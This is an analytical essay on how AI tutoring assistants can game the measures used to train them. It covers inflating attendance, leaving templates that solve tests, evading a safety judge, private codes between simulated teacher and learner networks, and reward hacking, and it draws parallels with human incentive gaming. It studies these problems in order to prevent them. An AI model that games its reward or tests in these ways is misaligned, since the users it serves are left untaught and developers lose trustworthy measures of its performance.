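Counting missing users as failures removes that incentive but also rewards the assistant for raising attendance. Suppose half of all users would pass the test, and users of all abilities are equally likely to return. An assistant that raises attendance from 40% to 80% by sending reminders then doubles its score from 20% to 40%. The developer should therefore send the same invitations to everyone on a list drawn up before the help began. Even so, people who enjoyed their sessions may be more willing to return. Paying a small random sample enough that nearly all of them take the test would show how much attendance distorts the main result.

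### Notes and tools that do the work

An assistant can leave behind something that solves the problem for the user. After helping someone total a column, it might save a template that totals any column. The user could then pass next week's test by pasting in new numbers, even with the assistant switched off and its messages hidden.

Leaving a user with a template is useful, and a user who will always have it may need nothing else. But it becomes gaming if the developer counts what the user does with the template as the user's own ability. An assistant rewarded this way has a reason to make templates even for people who want to learn, since one template can solve every near-transfer variant of a task.

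To prevent this, users could take the test on a blank spreadsheet, with only the ordinary tools they will have later. The developer has to check saved files, scripts and settings as well as the conversation. This is difficult when the users are programmers, because a small library the assistant helped write may be a normal part of their work. The test can let them keep the library and ask them to change it for a new purpose, which shows whether they understand it.

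### Simulators, judges and private codes

A judge can also reward the wrong thing. He and colleagues found that when their reward emphasised friendliness, the medical tutor became too agreeable and sometimes softened or skipped corrections of dangerous reasoning. They added a veto that replaces the whole reward with −15 when a response contains unsafe advice or another serious failure. The veto applied to 8–12% of responses early in training and fewer than 2% later.

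This suggests that the tutor learned to avoid what the judge could detect, but it doesn't show how many unsafe responses the judge missed. The veto also covered badly formatted responses. It didn't cover early diagnoses, so this doesn't show that they became rarer.

An assistant trained with a simulated learner may also raise its score by developing a private code with that learner. OpenAI described an extreme version in early work on machine teaching, where one neural network chose examples and another guessed the concept behind them. If both networks trained together, the teacher might convey "dog" with pictures of llamas and motorcycles, or "rectangle" with two dots that looked random to a person. The student guessed correctly, but nobody else could have learned the concept from those examples.

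*Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017) compares the teacher and student networks to an encoder and a decoder. Training them jointly rewards them for agreeing on any code, so the paper instead trains the student first, on randomly chosen examples with the correct labels. The teacher then has to find examples that this student already understands. It learned to show a rectangle by its corners, and to teach "red" with a large red square and a small red circle with a border, which share only their colour. People given the teacher's examples guessed the concept more often than people given random ones.

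A tutor can still exploit the quirks of a frozen learner like Eduardo's, even though the learner can't adapt to the tutor's code. An odd phrase might prompt Llama to write out a useful method but mean nothing to a child. Macina and colleagues warn of overfitting to a single learner's weaknesses and recommend training with several different learners. That would discourage the tutor from relying on quirks peculiar to one model, but not on those that all language models share. A developer who updates the simulated learner during training should also fit it to results from people, because updating it to increase the tutor's reward would bring back the private codes.

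### Correct answers without registered progress

In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) looked for signs of gaming in the records of two mathematics platforms. They counted how often a student answered correctly but the student's recorded mastery did not increase. This happened in 90,485 of 340,988 interactions (26.5%) on Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese platform, and in 6,269 of 199,605 (3.1%) in XES3G5M, a dataset from a Chinese platform. They conclude that reward hacking, a common name for gaming by a trained model, can be observed directly in deployed systems.

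The count comes from existing records, and nothing links the correct answers to a tutor that was trying to raise a reward, so it doesn't support that conclusion. A correct answer might also not register as progress because the student may already know the topic, or the platform may require several correct answers before it raises the mastery level. For XES3G5M, Olukola and Rahimi estimated mastery from the correct answers, so any mismatch probably has more to do with their formula than with learning.

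The simulations show reward hacking only because the researchers built it in. In the simplest one, the tutor can choose an action that earns 1 and teaches nothing, or one that earns 0.6 and always teaches. An ordinary algorithm chose the useless action 99.9% of the time. MC-CPO, which limits the use of actions that bring no progress and offers a new topic only when the student's estimated mastery of earlier topics is high enough, chose it 0.04% of the time. In a longer simulated course with five topics, the figures were 93% for the ordinary algorithm and 30% for MC-CPO.

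The later experiments based on the two platforms are also weaker evidence than they seem. Without the constraints, all five scores reported for XES3G5M are the same, to the precision given, as those from an earlier, purely simulated course. This suggests the student records had little influence on the result.

### Why people respond in the same way

Gaming was a problem with people long before anyone trained a language model. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Their main argument, however, concerns honest teachers:

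1. A teacher divides limited attention between basic skills, which a test measures, and skills such as creative thinking, which it doesn't.
2. A bonus for test scores makes attention to basic skills more rewarding.
3. The teacher moves attention away from the untested skills, unless teaching one kind makes it easier to teach the other.
4. The school should therefore set the bonus below the full value of the basic skills.

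If the test measures basic skills without error, the best bonus per unit is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2 \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more attention to tested and untested skills, respectively. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's cost of effort, is how much attention untested skills lose for each extra unit given to tested ones. With B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 2, the best bonus is 0.4 if the ratio is 0.3 and zero if it is 0.5. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁.

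Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse a case where the unmeasured task is essential and competes directly with the measured one for attention. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all the attention to it, so a fixed wage is best. This assumes people will do some useful work without a bonus.

Eduardo's prompts to work independently disappeared, probably because a conversation has a limited number of turns. Encouragement was already rare and stayed at about 2% of the tutor's moves, perhaps because it took up very little space.

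Using the follow-up score only for evaluation, not for training, is equivalent to paying a fixed wage. This makes sense if the model already teaches fairly well and the test misses much of what matters. Another option, from Holmstrom and Milgrom, is to restrict competing activities when the desired one is hard to measure. Eduardo's gates do this by ruling out handover, since rewarding good explanations directly would require a reliable way to measure them.

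### Job-training centres and their reporting dates

A US job-training programme shows how gaming can continue as the rules change. Under a 1982 act, more than 620 local centres trained disadvantaged people for work. The Department of Labor gave larger budgets to centres that did well on measures such as the share of trainees who had a job when the centre closed their case. Courty and Marschke describe how the centres and the department responded to each other in *Making Government Accountable* (2003).

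The department cared about how much training raised people's earnings, but measuring that was slow and expensive. An experiment at 16 centres took seven years and cost over $21 million by one estimate. The employment rate was much quicker to collect, but it also counted people who would have found work anyway. The department partly corrected for this by setting each centre's target according to the local job market and the people it served.

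The centres could also choose when to close a case. Under an earlier programme, some people had stayed enrolled for two or three years after their last contact, so the department made centres close a case after 90 days without training. Centres then closed the cases of trainees who already had jobs immediately. They usually closed the others as soon as the person found work or, failing that, on the last day allowed. Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been 20% lower on average if centres had reported everyone on the day training ended.

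At the end of the year, centres tended to report their remaining unemployed trainees sooner when they were so far above or below their target that more failures would hardly affect that year's award. A centre just above its target had reason to hold the failures back until the following year. The trainees' needs don't explain this pattern, which suggests that centres weren't waiting in order to help people find work.

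The centres that gamed the most had the smallest earnings gains per person. Courty and Marschke think monitoring cases took resources away from training. But badly run centres might have been more inclined to game, which would produce the same correlation. Their later article, *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), concludes that gaming harmed the programme's true goal.

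### Whether later tests remove the incentive or move it

In 1990 the department began to judge centres on people's work and earnings over the three months after their cases closed. The exact reporting date then mattered less, because a job held on one convenient day no longer counted as a full success. The change should also have encouraged training with longer-lasting effects.

Courty and Marschke surveyed the staff of 13 centres about the change. Nine of the 11 administrators who answered this part said case managers had begun monitoring people until the three months ended. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances during that time, and case managers pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. All the administrators said contact stopped after that. Some of this help may have had lasting value, but Courty and Marschke suggest that the new measures may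 simply have moved the centres' attention forward by three months.

An assistant could also raise its users' scores on a later test without teaching them. Delaying the test removes the reward for tricks whose effects fade quickly, such as getting a person to repeat an answer. But if the assistant is still available between the session and the test, it can offer a refresher the night before. A delay also doesn't address tools the user keeps, and it gives weaker users more time to drop out. On balance, a later test is better than an immediate one, but if the date is known, some of the incentive shifts to the period just before the test.

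Choosing the test date at random makes last-minute coaching less effective. Suppose a refresher raises scores for two days. One refresher is enough if the date is known, but if the test can fall on any day in a month, one covers about 7% of the dates and it takes 15 to cover them all. Fifteen refreshers give the user regular practice throughout the month, which may well teach something. The developer must also keep the date from the user until the test begins, or the user can ask the assistant for help the day before.

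A developer also needs a way to notice gaming that nobody predicted. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke suggest comparing how closely a measure tracks the true goal before and after people are rewarded for it. A weaker correlation afterward is a sign of gaming. For an assistant, the developer could check how closely training scores track users' results on delayed tests, both before and after the model is trained.

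That check can miss gaming that affects everyone equally. Education Next gives the example of schools that all spend three weeks on test preparation. Differences in their scores still track differences in achievement, even though the preparation built few lasting skills. The developer should compare averages as well as correlations. If training scores rise by 20 points while results stay flat on a delayed test not used in training, the assistant has probably found a way to raise the score without teaching, even if the two sets of scores are still correlated.
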